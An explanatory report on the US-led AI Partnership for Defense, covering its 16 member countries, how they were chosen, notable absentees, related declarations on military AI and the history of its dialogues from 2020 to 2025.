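# Membership of the AI Partnership for Defense and the growth of its dialogues

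## What the Partnership is and which militaries joined

The AI Partnership for Defense is a forum in which defence ministries and armed forces compare how they adopt artificial intelligence. The US Defense Department started it in September 2020 with 13 member countries: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Israel, Japan, Norway, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined in May 2021, bringing the total to 16. Official accounts of later meetings give the same total, most recently for a meeting in June 2025.

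The Partnership is a forum for discussion, not an alliance or an arms programme. Its members hold numbered meetings, which the host at first called dialogues, where officials tell one another what they have tried at home and what problems they ran into.

### The office that runs it

The Partnership began in the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), an office that the U.S. Department of Defense created in 2018. The department's AI strategy of that year made the JAIC the focal point for carrying it out. The JAIC's work was domestic, mainly helping the department's own components adopt AI, and dealings with foreign militaries were an addition to that work. Mark Beall, the JAIC's chief of strategy and policy, had been working on international cooperation for about 18 months when the Partnership first met, according to Breaking Defense's *13 nations meet on ethics for military AI* (2020).

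The idea of a common forum came out of smaller talks with friendly countries. Stephanie Culberson, who headed the JAIC's international AI policy, told Defense News in early 2021 that those talks had shown that many ministries had trouble getting AI projects beyond a small scale, training people to work with the technology, and overcoming an internal culture that resisted it. She also said that the United States and its allies had failed for decades to treat data as a resource, and she doubted that the Pentagon could still retrieve everything it had collected in 20 years of war in Afghanistan. She reasoned that if they all had the same problems, some of the strongest countries might as well work on them together.

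This is the founder's account of its own idea, but the early agendas fit it. The first meeting dealt with ethics, the second with data, and the third with staff.

In 2022 the Pentagon absorbed the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), and the Partnership moved with it. Successive heads of the CDAO have taken part in the Partnership's meetings. Craig Martell opened the seventh in June 2023 alongside Norway's defence minister, the CDAO reported at the time. His successor, Radha Plumb, spoke at the opening of the ninth in April 2024 (CDAO, 2024), and Douglas Matty opened the eleventh in June 2025 (CDAO, 2025).

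### Thirteen countries, twelve partners

The founding meeting took place online on 15 and 16 September 2020. Breaking Defense reported that some 100 officials attended, about 20 of them American. They spent the first day on ethical principles and military uses of AI, and the second on how to put such principles into practice.

Reports of the meeting differ on how many partners the Pentagon had. The confusion began with the official release, in which JAIC (2020) announced a meeting with forces "from 13 nations" but listed only 12 delegations, leaving out the United States. Defense One's *France, Israel, S. Korea, Japan, Others Join Pentagon’s AI Partnership* referred to "13 partner nations" and counted the United States among them. In *U.S. Military Wants to Bring Allies into AI Fold*, Harper (2020) wrote of officials from 13 nations "including" 12 named ones, which could suggest that another,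 unnamed country attended.

Thirteen countries met: the United States, as host, and 12 partners. *DoD Joint AI Center Facilitates Third International AI Dialogue for Defense* (2021) confirms this count, since it describes growth from 13 to 16 through three named additions and includes the United States in the full list of 16. The same release mistakenly refers to "16 allied and partner nations", although only 15 of the 16 were allies and partners of the United States. *DoD Joint AI Center participates in the fourth International AI Dialogue* (October 2021) repeats the phrase. The Partnership therefore has one fewer foreign member than the official figure suggests.

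### What membership involves

Trabucco (2020), in *AI Partnership for Defense is a Step in the Right Direction*, noted that the Pentagon offered few details about the forum beyond a statement that it "seeks to provide values-based global leadership in defense" on adopting AI. The JAIC's release on the founding meeting is a little more concrete. Members were to discuss their policies, approaches and challenges, and the forum was to serve as a marketplace for policy ideas. Over the following year, the JAIC hoped to work towards "potential frameworks" and new tools for sharing data across borders, developing technology together, and improving interoperability, which is the ability of different countries' forces and systems to work together in an operation. These were aims and did not oblige any member to share data.

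Members did not have to accept the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted in February 2020, although the Partnership's first meeting dealt with principles of this kind. Beall and Culberson both told Defense One that accepting the US text was not a condition of joining. Beall wanted allies to adopt principles of their own, and Culberson said that the Americans meant to show how they had arrived at theirs, not to talk others into them. The situation a year later supports their accounts. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), a survey of allied thinking, found in August 2021 that the United States was still the only country to have formally adopted ethical principles for defence. By then the Partnership had 15 other members, and the survey found no public position on responsible military AI from two of the founders, Japan and South Korea.

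In practice, members attend meetings and talk. Culberson said the meetings were less stiff than the usual encounters between militaries, with roundtables, case studies, and short TED-style talks in which a ministry explained how it had tackled a problem. Later meetings added exercises. At the fifth, according to the CDAO, the group worked through scenarios about dealing with industry and universities.

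Members can also host dialogues. Britain was the first to do so, hosting the fourth in October 2021, as the UK Ministry of Defence announced in *UK MOD host international AI Defence partnership forum*. Norway's defence ministry co-hosted with the CDAO in June 2023. Hosting takes staff time and a minister's morning, which is more than attending requires. The Pentagon has remained the organiser, though, and most people see the forum as belonging to it; Dutch ministers still called it "American" in 2025.

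Defense News reported in early 2021 that the Partnership was preparing militaries to be "AI-ready", in Culberson's phrase, and that members were not developing AI systems together. Culberson wanted to spend two years on foundations, including some way to assess whether a member had become ready. She thought that after a few years the countries might consider developing a common capability for pooling data. Beall had named much the same thing as his personal goal at the founding. It is hard to tell from outside whether either plan made progress. In its account of the June 2025 meeting, the CDAO described an exchange of best practices and mentioned neither a readiness test nor a jointly built system.

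The Partnership also appears to have little formal legal basis. The host mentions no treaty, charter, membership fee or secretariat in its releases on the meetings of September 2020, May 2021, June 2023 and June 2025. Founding rules may still exist, since a group of defence ministries may well keep its terms of reference private. But a treaty would be difficult to hide, and the hosting office appears to do the work of a secretariat.

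Trabucco saw early that operating without a treaty left the Partnership with a problem of "legal interoperability". Each member brings its own laws and its own reading of international law, so a project that is lawful for one may not be lawful for another. She expected the problem to be greatest in Europe, home to seven of the 12 foreign founders, because European data rules could obstruct the sharing that the Americans hoped for and might make special agreements necessary. Stanley-Lockman's account suggests that the obstacle may be smaller. The European Union's data protection law and its newer rules on AI clearly exempt defence, although some European countries choose to apply the data protection law to their armed forces anyway. The difficulty would therefore vary between ministries. It also remains theoretical while members share experience rather than data, which may be one reason the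 Partnership has been able to continue without a treaty.

### Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore

The Partnership expanded only once, eight months after its founding. In its release on the third dialogue, held on 26 and 27 May 2021, the JAIC announced that the Partnership had grown that month from 13 to 16 countries "by adding Germany, the Netherlands, and Singapore". It did not give the exact date, say who had approved the additions, or explain why these three countries were chosen. Neither the German nor the Singaporean ministry seems to have issued its own public statement about joining.

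Singapore had the clearest earlier tie to the JAIC. In June 2019, within a few months of Beall taking up his post, the JAIC held a multi-day technology exchange on disaster relief with Singapore's Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA), which develops and buys technology for the country's armed forces. According to DSTA (2019), the two sides wanted to use AI to help rescuers find people faster after earthquakes, cyclones and floods, and they also discussed working together in other areas later. Disaster relief was a sensible place to begin because the region has many disasters and hardly anyone objects to such work.

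Stanley-Lockman records that Singapore prepared preliminary principles for AI in its defence establishment in March 2021, two months before it joined the Partnership. Ng (2024), in *Remarks by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, also dated the principles to 2021 and summarised them as responsible, robust, reliable and safe AI. No public evidence shows that Singapore drew up the principles in order to join, despite the close timing, and most other members had no such document.

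In July 2024 the U.S. Department of Defense reported that the two countries had signed a statement of intent to cooperate on data, analytics and AI. They evidently still needed a separate document after three years together in the Partnership. Countries that want to do more than exchange information seem to use the Partnership more for meeting than for settling terms.

Germany and the Netherlands had no comparable, well-documented exchange with the JAIC before they joined. Their links ran through Europe and NATO. Both had written a discussion paper on AI in defence with Estonia, Finland and France, three founders of the Partnership, and in February 2021 NATO's defence ministers endorsed a strategy on emerging technologies. The two countries appear to have had at least as much to learn from the Partnership as to contribute. Stanley-Lockman classed their views on responsible military AI as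 "nascent", behind those of France, Australia, Britain and Canada. The German government was focusing mostly on arms control and autonomous weapons, and had left much of the practical work to industry. Engineers at Airbus, for example, were trying out a civilian EU checklist for trustworthy AI on a planned European combat aircraft system.

Of the three newcomers, only the Netherlands has a clear statement of membership from its own ministers. In a letter to parliament of 15 December 2025, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025), the ministers of defence and foreign affairs wrote that the defence ministry belongs to the Partnership, and that the country uses it and a separate political declaration on military AI to exchange knowledge and explore chances to cooperate. They expected gains for Dutch technology and transatlantic relations, but did not say when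 the ministry joined. The passage is very short and appears under "other initiatives", after several pages on UN talks and the summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands began, so the government evidently considers the Partnership useful but secondary.

### The members and their dates of joining

The last column gives each country's formal defence tie to the United States at the time it joined.

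| Country | Joined | Tie to the United States on joining |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | September 2020 | Treaty ally outside NATO |
| Canada | September 2020 | NATO |
| Denmark | September 2020 | NATO |
| Estonia | September 2020 | NATO |
| Finland | September 2020 | No mutual defence treaty |
| France | September 2020 | NATO |
| Germany | May 2021 | NATO |
| Israel | September 2020 | No mutual defence treaty |
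| Japan | September 2020 | Treaty ally outside NATO |
| Netherlands | May 2021 | NATO |
| Norway | September 2020 | NATO |
| Singapore | May 2021 | No mutual defence treaty |
| South Korea | September 2020 | Treaty ally outside NATO |
| Sweden | September 2020 | No mutual defence treaty |
| United Kingdom | September 2020 | NATO |
| United States | September 2020 | Founder and host |

Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO, in 2023 and 2024 respectively, leaving Israel and Singapore as the Partnership's only members without a mutual defence treaty with the United States. Stanley-Lockman saw the inclusion of countries without such a treaty as one of the forum's practical advantages, because they and the allies can borrow from each other's approaches.

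As of December 2026, no country is known to have joined or left after May 2021. The best evidence is the official count. The UK Ministry of Defence gave 16 nations for the meeting it hosted in 2021, which is somewhat stronger evidence because it comes from a member and not from the Pentagon. The CDAO then reported 16 in June 2023, April 2024, October 2024 (*In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement*, 2024) and June 2025. The total would also have stayed the same if one country had left and another had joined, but nothing suggests that this happened.

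The count also goes only as far as the June meeting. The account of that meeting was still the newest entry on the CDAO's blog in mid-December 2025. The Dutch letter, written in the present tense that month, is later evidence, but only for one country.

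## How countries were chosen and which were left out

The JAIC seems never to have published a rule for choosing members. Its officials described the selection to reporters between September 2020 and February 2021, when they expected the Partnership to grow quickly. Their accounts overlap but differ slightly.

### What officials said about joining

Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, announced the forum the week before it first met. According to The Sociable's *Joint AI Center hosts first-ever AI Partnership for Defense* (2020), he promised a group of "more than 10 nations" and expected to bring in "even more countries" over the following year. After the founding meeting, the JAIC repeated the forecast and said the organisers were already talking to other possible partners.

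After speaking to Beall, Breaking Defense reported that the JAIC had been in touch with "40 to 50" friendly nations and that he hoped more of them would join. The outlet described the 12 foreign founders as the countries most enthusiastic about the JAIC's outreach. That description is the reporter's, not Beall's, but was presumably based on the interview. If all 15 of today's foreign members were among those 40 to 50 nations, then roughly 25 to 35 governments that the JAIC had spoken to by 2020 have never joined.

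Other accounts stress strength more than enthusiasm. Trabucco understood from the JAIC that the founding meeting had gathered the nations furthest along in developing AI. In February 2021, Culberson told Defense News that she had wanted to bring together "some of the strongest nations that are really focused on this" in their defence sectors. In its release on the founding meeting, the JAIC mentioned neither quality and called the participants "like-minded", a term it does not seem to have defined in public.

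In January, JAIC spokesman Arlo Abrahamson said the founders would discuss "how and when other states could join" over the coming months, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s AI Center Steers International Forum to Advance Military Tech Cooperation* (2021). A few weeks later, Culberson spoke of an "open door" for more allies. She said other nations had already shown interest, but the members planned to set admission standards before expanding.

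By early 2021, interest alone was no longer enough for a country to join. Three countries were admitted that May, but neither the JAIC nor its successor appears ever to have published admission standards. The members may have agreed on standards privately, or only on which three countries to admit.

### Four possible criteria

The officials' remarks and the list of members suggest four criteria that the JAIC might have used: a treaty alliance with the United States, democratic values, military AI activity, and eagerness to take part.

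A defence treaty with the United States was neither necessary nor sufficient for membership. Finland, Sweden, Israel and Singapore joined without one, while Italy, Spain, Poland and Turkey have been NATO allies throughout and are not members. Most NATO countries have not joined. The table counts the United States as both a member and an ally.

| Date | Partnership members | Members in NATO | All NATO allies | NATO allies outside the Partnership |
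|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 13 | 7 | 30 | 23 |
| May 2021 | 16 | 9 | 30 | 21 |
| Since March 2024 | 16 | 11 | 32 | 21 |

Finland and Sweden already belonged to the Partnership when they joined NATO, so the number of NATO members outside it stayed at 21.

Among European countries, older technical ties with the Pentagon match membership in the Partnership more closely than NATO membership does. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) listed 11 countries that had bilateral agreements with the Pentagon on testing and evaluation. Under these agreements, each side can pay to use the other's test facilities and can post staff there. Ten of the 11, all but Italy, are in the Partnership. The overlap may mean only that the Pentagon already knew these countries' ministries well. Neither Beall nor Culberson mentioned such agreements in their interviews, and the agreements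 cannot explain why Estonia, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea are members.

American officials cited democratic values more often than anything else. Alka Patel, who led the JAIC's AI ethics team, told Harper that the founders agreed that democratic values needed to be central to how they design and use AI. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, spoke of "shared democratic norms and values" at the meeting that followed Singapore's entry. Singapore is an awkward case because one party has governed it continuously since independence.

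On paper, Singapore subscribes to such values. In June 2020 it signed the founding statement of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (2020), a separate, non-military initiative that committed its members to AI consistent with human rights and "shared democratic values". Of the 14 countries that signed, nine are in the defence forum and five (India, Italy, Mexico, New Zealand and Slovenia) are not. Professing these values may therefore be a condition of membership, but it does not explain why some countries that profess them are not members.

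Military AI activity is harder to test as a criterion, because the JAIC published no measure of it. The available evidence suggests there was no strict threshold. Trabucco thought that the Netherlands lagged behind some of its neighbours in AI and that Germany was reluctant to use it militarily, yet both countries were members within eight months of the founding. Some of the militaries most active in AI are outside the Partnership. *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, by the students Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) for a project commissioned by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, uses the United States, France, Britain, China, Russia and India as case studies, and the last three are not members. It describes Chinese military engineers training AI to coordinate swarms of drones, and Russian software that extracts coordinates from drone video or calculates artillery fire.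 The study is recent and gives little evidence of who was ahead in 2020, but it is enough to show that having advanced military AI does not qualify a rival for membership.

Of the possible criteria, eagerness best fits the odd mix of founders. It is also the hardest to check, because the only public sign that a country was eager in 2020 is that it attended. Testing it properly would require the list of the 40 to 50 governments and their replies, and the JAIC released neither. Eagerness also doesn't explain why interested countries that Culberson knew of were still waiting in the months after the founding. Most likely, the JAIC approached friendly governments that it already dealt with, began with those that responded best, and added three more once the members had agreed to them.

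### The main absentees

A country's absence does not show whether the JAIC passed it over or it declined to join. No government appears to have said publicly that it turned down an invitation, so no absent country can safely be listed as having declined.

China and Russia are the only countries that were clearly left out. Beall did not expect either to join any time soon, and Esper, in the speech announcing the forum, contrasted American leadership on AI with that of Beijing and Moscow. The JAIC presumably did not invite them. Beall did say, however, that the Americans would welcome it if competitors adopted responsible AI.

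The reasons for the other countries' absence are unknown, and New Zealand's absence is the most surprising. It shares intelligence with Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States through Five Eyes, and those four countries were all founders of the Partnership. Distrust is very unlikely to be the reason, since Stanley-Lockman described Five Eyes as one of the easiest settings for cooperation on military AI because its members trust each other so much. The five were also running a joint three-year research programme on trustworthy AI and its legal implications. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Stanley-Lockman's work, also named New Zealand among the "optimal partners" for one of its proposed joint AI initiatives.

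New Zealand may have lacked the capacity to take part. In a 2018 exercise in Australia, the Five Eyes countries tried out software that was meant to let one operator control 17 different uncrewed systems. Stanley-Lockman reports that the components came from the other four countries. This is weak evidence, however, and Estonia, a much smaller country, was a founding member. New Zealand may also have felt that Five Eyes already gave it what it needed, but Australia, Britain and Canada had the same access and still joined.

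India has no defence treaty with the United States, but the two countries cooperate closely. They renewed their ten-year defence framework in October 2025, and the Pentagon's *Framework for the U.S.-India Major Defense Partnership* (2025) calls for closer interoperability in every domain, including cyberspace. In February 2026 India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led technology alliance centred on semiconductors (Fortune, 2026), so it evidently has no general objection to joining US-led technology groups. CSET had suggested India as a partner for research on privacy-preserving machine learning, which lets countries analyse data without exposing personal information. It is not publicly known whether India was invited to join the AI Partnership for Defense.

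Timing may be the main reason Ukraine is not a member. Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, nine months after the Partnership last admitted anyone. The war has since made Ukraine one of the most experienced users of military AI, and Grantland and colleagues report that Russian officials admitted to being one and a half to two years behind. As a forum for comparing practical experience, the Partnership would have good reason to want Ukraine as a member, but there is no public evidence of an application or an invitation.

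Among the larger NATO allies, Italy's absence is the most surprising, given its testing agreement with the Pentagon. Stanley-Lockman noted that Italy was also one of five countries negotiating a joint transatlantic test programme. The other four, Britain, France, Germany and the United States, are all in the Partnership. Spain is also interested in the subject, since it hosted the third international summit on responsible military AI in February 2026. There is even less evidence to explain the absence of Poland and Turkey. Any of the four may have declined to join, never heard from the JAIC, or asked too late.

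### Trabucco's warning about Europe

In October 2020, soon after the Partnership began and before Germany and the Netherlands had joined, Trabucco argued that the absence of some of Europe's "heavy hitters" could point to a deeper split over military AI, both across the Atlantic and within Europe. France had launched a military AI strategy in 2019, with more money and a committee to promote ethical development, while Germany preferred to talk about AI's benefits for the economy and society. She concluded that the United States had not yet worked out how to win over hesitant Europeans and would have to deal with these differences if it wanted the Partnership to be a counterweight to China and Russia.

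Beall had rejected that last premise a few weeks earlier. "It's not about countering anybody," he told Breaking Defense. He said like-minded countries were coming together around values such as human rights and international humanitarian law. If he was right, the members did not need a common strategy on military AI, and Germany could attend the meetings and discuss its doubts there.

Germany's entry in 2021 supports Beall on this point. Germany was still reluctant about military AI but joined anyway, probably because membership committed it to so little. Trabucco read too much into Germany's absence, which lasted only eight months.

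She has the better case on the purpose of the forum. When the JAIC announced Germany's entry, it also wrote about making the most of alliances "in an era of great power competition". Culberson wanted members to prepare together so that their systems would be compatible the "next time we need to go to war together". She also mentioned humanitarian missions, and neither her remarks nor the JAIC's make the Partnership a bloc against China. But countries that plan to fight together usually have some idea of whom they might fight, which Beall's description left out.

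### Calls for a larger group

The early forecasts of growth came from the Pentagon. Outside advisers were more reserved. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study the technology, published its final report in 2021. In the summary of the chapter on warfare, *AI and Warfare*, the commission urged the government to foster the Partnership as "a critical vehicle" for defence cooperation on AI, but did not call there for new members. It proposed a separate body, an Atlantic-Pacific Security Technology Partnership, to connect European and Indo-Pacific allies.

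Stanley-Lockman came closer to asking for enlargement. She found that the Pentagon's main arrangements for technical cooperation favoured Europe and neglected the Indo-Pacific, and she considered expanding and deepening that region's participation in the Partnership, along with other military research ties, a workable short-term approach. She argued that because governments had not formally negotiated the Partnership, it could include a broader selection of countries than a treaty could. No Indo-Pacific country has joined since she wrote.

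The host later said less about enlargement in its public statements. Radha Plumb, then head of the CDAO, told the members in October 2024 that the Partnership was a practical means of realising the promise of AI "in a way that is consistent with our values". In its account of that meeting, the CDAO said it hoped for more in-person meetings but did not mention new members. It did not raise the subject after the June 2025 meeting either.

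The partnership may have stayed small partly because a small group suits its host, the CDAO. The CDAO credited the "confidential setting" of the October 2024 meeting with encouraging candid discussion, and officials are less likely to admit to failed projects in front of 40 ministries than 15. But this is a guess, and the CDAO has not said that it stopped looking for members.

### The wider Political Declaration

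The United States also assembled a much larger group of countries around military AI, through the State Department and for a different purpose. In February 2023, at the first international summit on responsible military AI, held in The Hague, it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments can endorse its principles, which are non-binding. Under these principles, states should, for instance, follow international law and document their military AI well enough for their own defence staff to audit it.

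Support for the U.S.-launched pledge on responsible military AI grew quickly. The State Department announced 47 endorsing states in November 2023 (Vergun, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, 2023), and there were 54 by the first plenary meeting in March 2024 (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). The latest public figure appears to be the "almost 60" that Hicks gave in October 2024 (DefenseScoop, *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'*, 2024). That is between three and four times the size of the Partnership.

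At least 15 of the Partnership's 16 members have endorsed the declaration. Norway's status is uncertain because it was missing from the list the U.S. State Department (2023) issued that November but may have signed later. Israel was among the later endorsers. Countries that would look out of place in a confidential forum of close defence partners also endorsed the declaration, and CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) mentions Libya and the Dominican Republic.

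Several countries outside the Partnership have endorsed the US declaration on military AI. Italy, Spain and Turkey were on the list of endorsing states in November 2023, and New Zealand and Ukraine had joined by October 2024. Grantland and colleagues count every EU state among the signatories, which includes Poland. These six countries are therefore unlikely to be staying out of the Partnership because they reject the US approach to responsible use. India and Russia, which are also outside the Partnership, were not on the 2023 list.

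Some countries outside the Partnership took leading roles. At the March 2024 plenary, the endorsing states planned three working groups and chose Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States to chair them. Of the five, only Canada and the United States are in the Partnership.

Work on the declaration stopped after the change of US administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The endorsements remain formally in place, but the United States has turned away from such agreements. In October 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI that it had previously supported. At the summit in Spain four months later, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a new declaration, but the United States and China did not.

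Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that several delegates there said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments wary of signing joint texts. The transatlantic divide Trabucco anticipated had opened, though she had expected the reluctance to come from Europe. The Partnership has so far fared better than the declaration. The same US administration that let the declaration's work lapse hosted the Partnership's eleventh meeting in June 2025.

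## How the dialogues developed from 2020 on

The June 2025 meeting was the Partnership's eleventh in just under five years. Public accounts exist for nine of the eleven, most written by the American host. Blank cells in the table mark details that nobody seems to have published.

| No. | Date | Host | Theme | Format | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15–16 September 2020 | JAIC | Ethical principles | Online, two days | 13 |
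| 2 | January 2021 | JAIC | Data | Online, two days | 13 |
| 3 | 26–27 May 2021 | JAIC | Workforce | Online, two days | 16 |
| 4 | 20–21 October 2021 | UK Ministry of Defence | Governance | Online, two days | 16 |
| 5 | 2–3 March 2022 | Canada's defence department and armed forces | AI partnerships | Online, two days | 16 |
| 6 | Between March 2022 and June 2023 | | | Online | |
| 7 | 7–8 June 2023 | CDAO and Norway's defence ministry | Data quality | Online, two days | 16 |
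| 8 | Between June 2023 and April 2024 | | | Online | |
| 9 | 10–11 April 2024 | CDAO | Acquisition and partnerships | Online, two days | 16 |
| 10 | 28 October 2024 | CDAO | Responsible AI | In person in Reston, Virginia, one day | 16 |
| 11 | 25 June 2025 | CDAO | Use cases | One day | 16 |

Only the founding meeting has a public attendance figure, so the delegations may have grown or shrunk since then.

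The CDAO called the tenth meeting the first in person, after "3 years of virtual meetings". Four years had passed since the founding, but the remark implies that all nine earlier meetings were online, including those that Britain, Canada and Norway hosted. Hosting therefore seems to have meant preparing the programme more than receiving guests. The JAIC reported that Culberson credited the British team with the agenda of the fourth meeting. The UK Ministry of Defence coordinated its own side from Washington. There is no sign of a foreign host after Norway.

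No official account of the sixth or eighth meeting has turned up, and only the numbering of later meetings shows that they took place. The eighth may have dealt with command and control, the way commanders direct their forces and learn what is happening to them. In its account of the seventh meeting, the CDAO listed the forum's topics as AI ethics, data readiness, AI partnerships and human capital, and by the ninth it had added command and control. The connection to the eighth meeting is only a guess, because the CDAO left governance, the theme of the fourth meeting, out of all its lists and dropped command and control again in June 2025. The lists don't help with the sixth meeting, since the one from June 2023 contains only themes from the first five.

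### What happens at a meeting

Presentations, case studies and roundtables take up most of the time at the dialogues. At the seventh meeting, for example, speakers presented national, international and industry approaches to getting good data, including ways to label it, judge its quality and connect data that a ministry keeps in many separate systems.

The members also work through problems together. At the second meeting they did "scenario analyses" of data problems "from the back office to the front lines", as JAIC spokesman Arlo Abrahamson told Nextgov. They aimed to identify the main obstacles to interoperability and propose solutions. They used the same method at the fifth meeting. In Reston they held tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented situation without moving forces or equipment. The host has not published the scenarios, so it is hard to say how closely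 they resembled real operations.

The Reston meeting was also the first day of the CDAO's three-day forum on Responsible AI. It included panels and time for networking, which is hard to reproduce on a video call.

Each ministry is meant to adopt whatever suits it. After the fourth meeting, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then the JAIC's director, said that there was "not one size fits all" in governing AI, but that it was useful to hear how others did it and adapt their methods. John Turner, the CDAO's acting deputy for policy, made much the same point in 2023.

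Countries can join this way of working easily, but it does not by itself make their forces compatible. Sixteen ministries that each adapt an idea to their own needs may end up with 16 different systems. According to the JAIC's report after the third meeting, Culberson said that interoperability "goes beyond technical cooperation" and also requires reformed organisations, new policies, joint infrastructure and a shared ethical framework. A discussion forum can plausibly help with policies and ethics, but joint infrastructure needs money and engineers, and the Partnership is not known to have either.

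### From principles to use

Each of the first five meetings covered one thing that a ministry needs before it can use AI widely. After ethics and data, participants discussed how to recruit, train and keep people with the right skills, and how leaders can change an organisation's habits. At the British meeting, they discussed how standards, regulation and risk management could provide assurance about AI while leaving room for innovation.

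The fifth meeting focused on cooperation with outsiders. In JAIC's *DoD Joint AI Center Holds fifth International Dialogue for AI in Defense* (2022), Groen argued that companies, universities and civil society were largely driving the AI revolution, so defence ministries had to work with innovators beyond their traditional partners. Members compared ways to buy commercial technology and to protect the companies and laboratories behind it.

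Later meetings mostly covered these subjects again in a more practical form. In 2023, the discussion of data moved from readiness to quality. The April 2024 meeting covered partnerships again, along with acquisition (buying the technology), and the October meeting returned to ethics by discussing how to put Responsible AI into practice.

The eleventh meeting, subtitled "From Identification to Impact", was the first known to be devoted to use cases, the particular jobs that a military gives to AI. According to the CDAO, speakers described successes and difficulties with AI and "mission autonomy", and ways to put prototypes to practical use. Douglas Matty, then head of the CDAO, told members that the question was no longer whether to adopt such tools but how quickly and how responsibly.

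The emphasis moved from principles to use, but less sharply than the list of themes suggests. Breaking Defense reported that officials had already discussed military use cases at the founding meeting. The difference by 2025 was probably that ministries had more experience of their own to describe.

### The pace of the meetings

The JAIC planned a meeting every four months. At first it kept to this schedule, with meetings in September, January and May.

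The meetings became less frequent after the fifth, in March 2022. The first five took place over about 17.5 months, measured from the start of the first to the start of the fifth, an average of 4.4 months apart. The next six intervals, up to June 2025, took about 39.8 months, an average of 6.6 months each. On the original plan, the fifteenth meeting would have fallen in May 2025, but the Partnership held its eleventh the following month.

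The missing dates do not affect these averages, because the numbering shows how many meetings took place in each period. The slowest stretch came right after March 2022, when the Partnership met only once in the 15 months between its fifth and seventh meetings. The Pentagon was replacing the JAIC with the CDAO at the time, which may well have caused the delay. The pace then recovered to about one meeting every five months until April 2024. After that the gaps grew again, first to more than six months and then to almost eight.

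The meetings also became shorter. Every meeting of known length lasted two days until April 2024, and the two since then lasted one day each. The members met for a total of six days in 2021 and, as far as public accounts show, for one day in 2025.

The forum has not kept to its original timetable, and the host has not explained the change. This does not prove that members lost interest. Officials who have met for years may need fewer meetings, and in-person meetings take longer to arrange.

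### Early hopes and documented results

The first plans went well beyond meetings. Besides the data-sharing tools the JAIC had hoped for at the founding, Defense News' *For US and allies, prepping for AI warfare starts with the data* (2021) described other projects the countries might eventually take on together, such as pooling sensor readings from their machines to predict which parts were about to fail and replace them before a mission, or combining data on shipping and supplies. Megan Lamberth, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought the forum might lead to staff exchanges, which would help a Pentagon short of AI specialists.

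There is no public evidence that any of this has happened through the Partnership. None of the official accounts of the meetings mentions a shared dataset, a jointly developed system or the readiness test that Culberson wanted.

She had allowed two years for the foundations, until early 2023. In June 2023 the members were still discussing how to get good data. Martell, who then headed the CDAO, told them that good data was "a prerequisite" for AI that makes a difference, and that problems in acquiring and preparing it often held ministries back. The founders seem to have underestimated how long the groundwork would take. Culberson herself had said in 2021 that ministries mostly handled their data "not very well".

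The documented result of the dialogues is the exchange of experience. Some members have praised the Partnership publicly. Singapore's defence minister said that it "has been effective in bringing together like-minded countries" to promote the responsible use of military AI (Ng (2021), in *Welcome Address by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*). However, he said this less than five months after Singapore joined, and he did not credit the Partnership with changing what its members' armed forces do.

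No member appears to have named a policy or tool that it borrowed from another through the Partnership. Such borrowing is the most likely benefit of a forum like this, but outsiders would rarely notice it, because a ministry that copies a neighbour's training course has little reason to say where the idea came from. The Partnership may therefore have achieved more than its public accounts suggest. It probably has not produced the shared data or technology that its founders had in mind, since the ministries would have reason to publicise a working system that several of the 16 used.

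### Agreements between individual members

Members have also cooperated in pairs. The head of the CDAO signed the July 2024 statement of intent with Singapore for the United States. Lloyd Austin, then the US defense secretary, said it would strengthen interoperability and promote responsible use, according to Vergun (2024) in *U.S., Singapore Cooperate on Data Analytics, Artificial Intelligence*. The two countries agreed to hold technology discussions and exchange good practice, much as they already did in the Partnership.

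Singapore's defence ministry described the statement as part of a long collaboration on defence technology under agreements from 2005 and 2015, according to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for US government contractors. Those agreements are older than the Partnership and the JAIC, so both countries' membership of the forum and the CDAO's role in running it are not enough to show that the forum led to the statement.

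A year earlier, in August 2023, Martell had visited Singapore, South Korea and Japan, all members of the Partnership. He discussed closer bilateral and multilateral ties with his counterparts but signed nothing, according to the Potomac Officers Club. Knowing one another from the forum may have made such talks easier, though no official is on record as saying so.

### The American host since the eleventh meeting

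The Pentagon has since moved and renamed the office that runs the Partnership. In August 2025 it made the CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes this change.

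In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a new AI strategy that put speed first and called for an "AI first" fighting force. It changed what Responsible AI means in practice. According to GAO, under the strategy the Pentagon is to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Such policies are typically a supplier's rules about what customers may do with its model. The strategy also made a model's "objectivity" a main criterion for buying it.

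The Partnership had discussed responsible AI in Reston only 15 months earlier. Other members may not share the new American emphasis, which would give the Partnership more to discuss but might make it harder to agree on a common approach.

GAO also found that the CDAO had too few people working on Responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled only three of 10 authorised positions as of February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases by then. It is not public whether the staff who run the Partnership come from the same small team. If they do, the shortage could easily delay a meeting.

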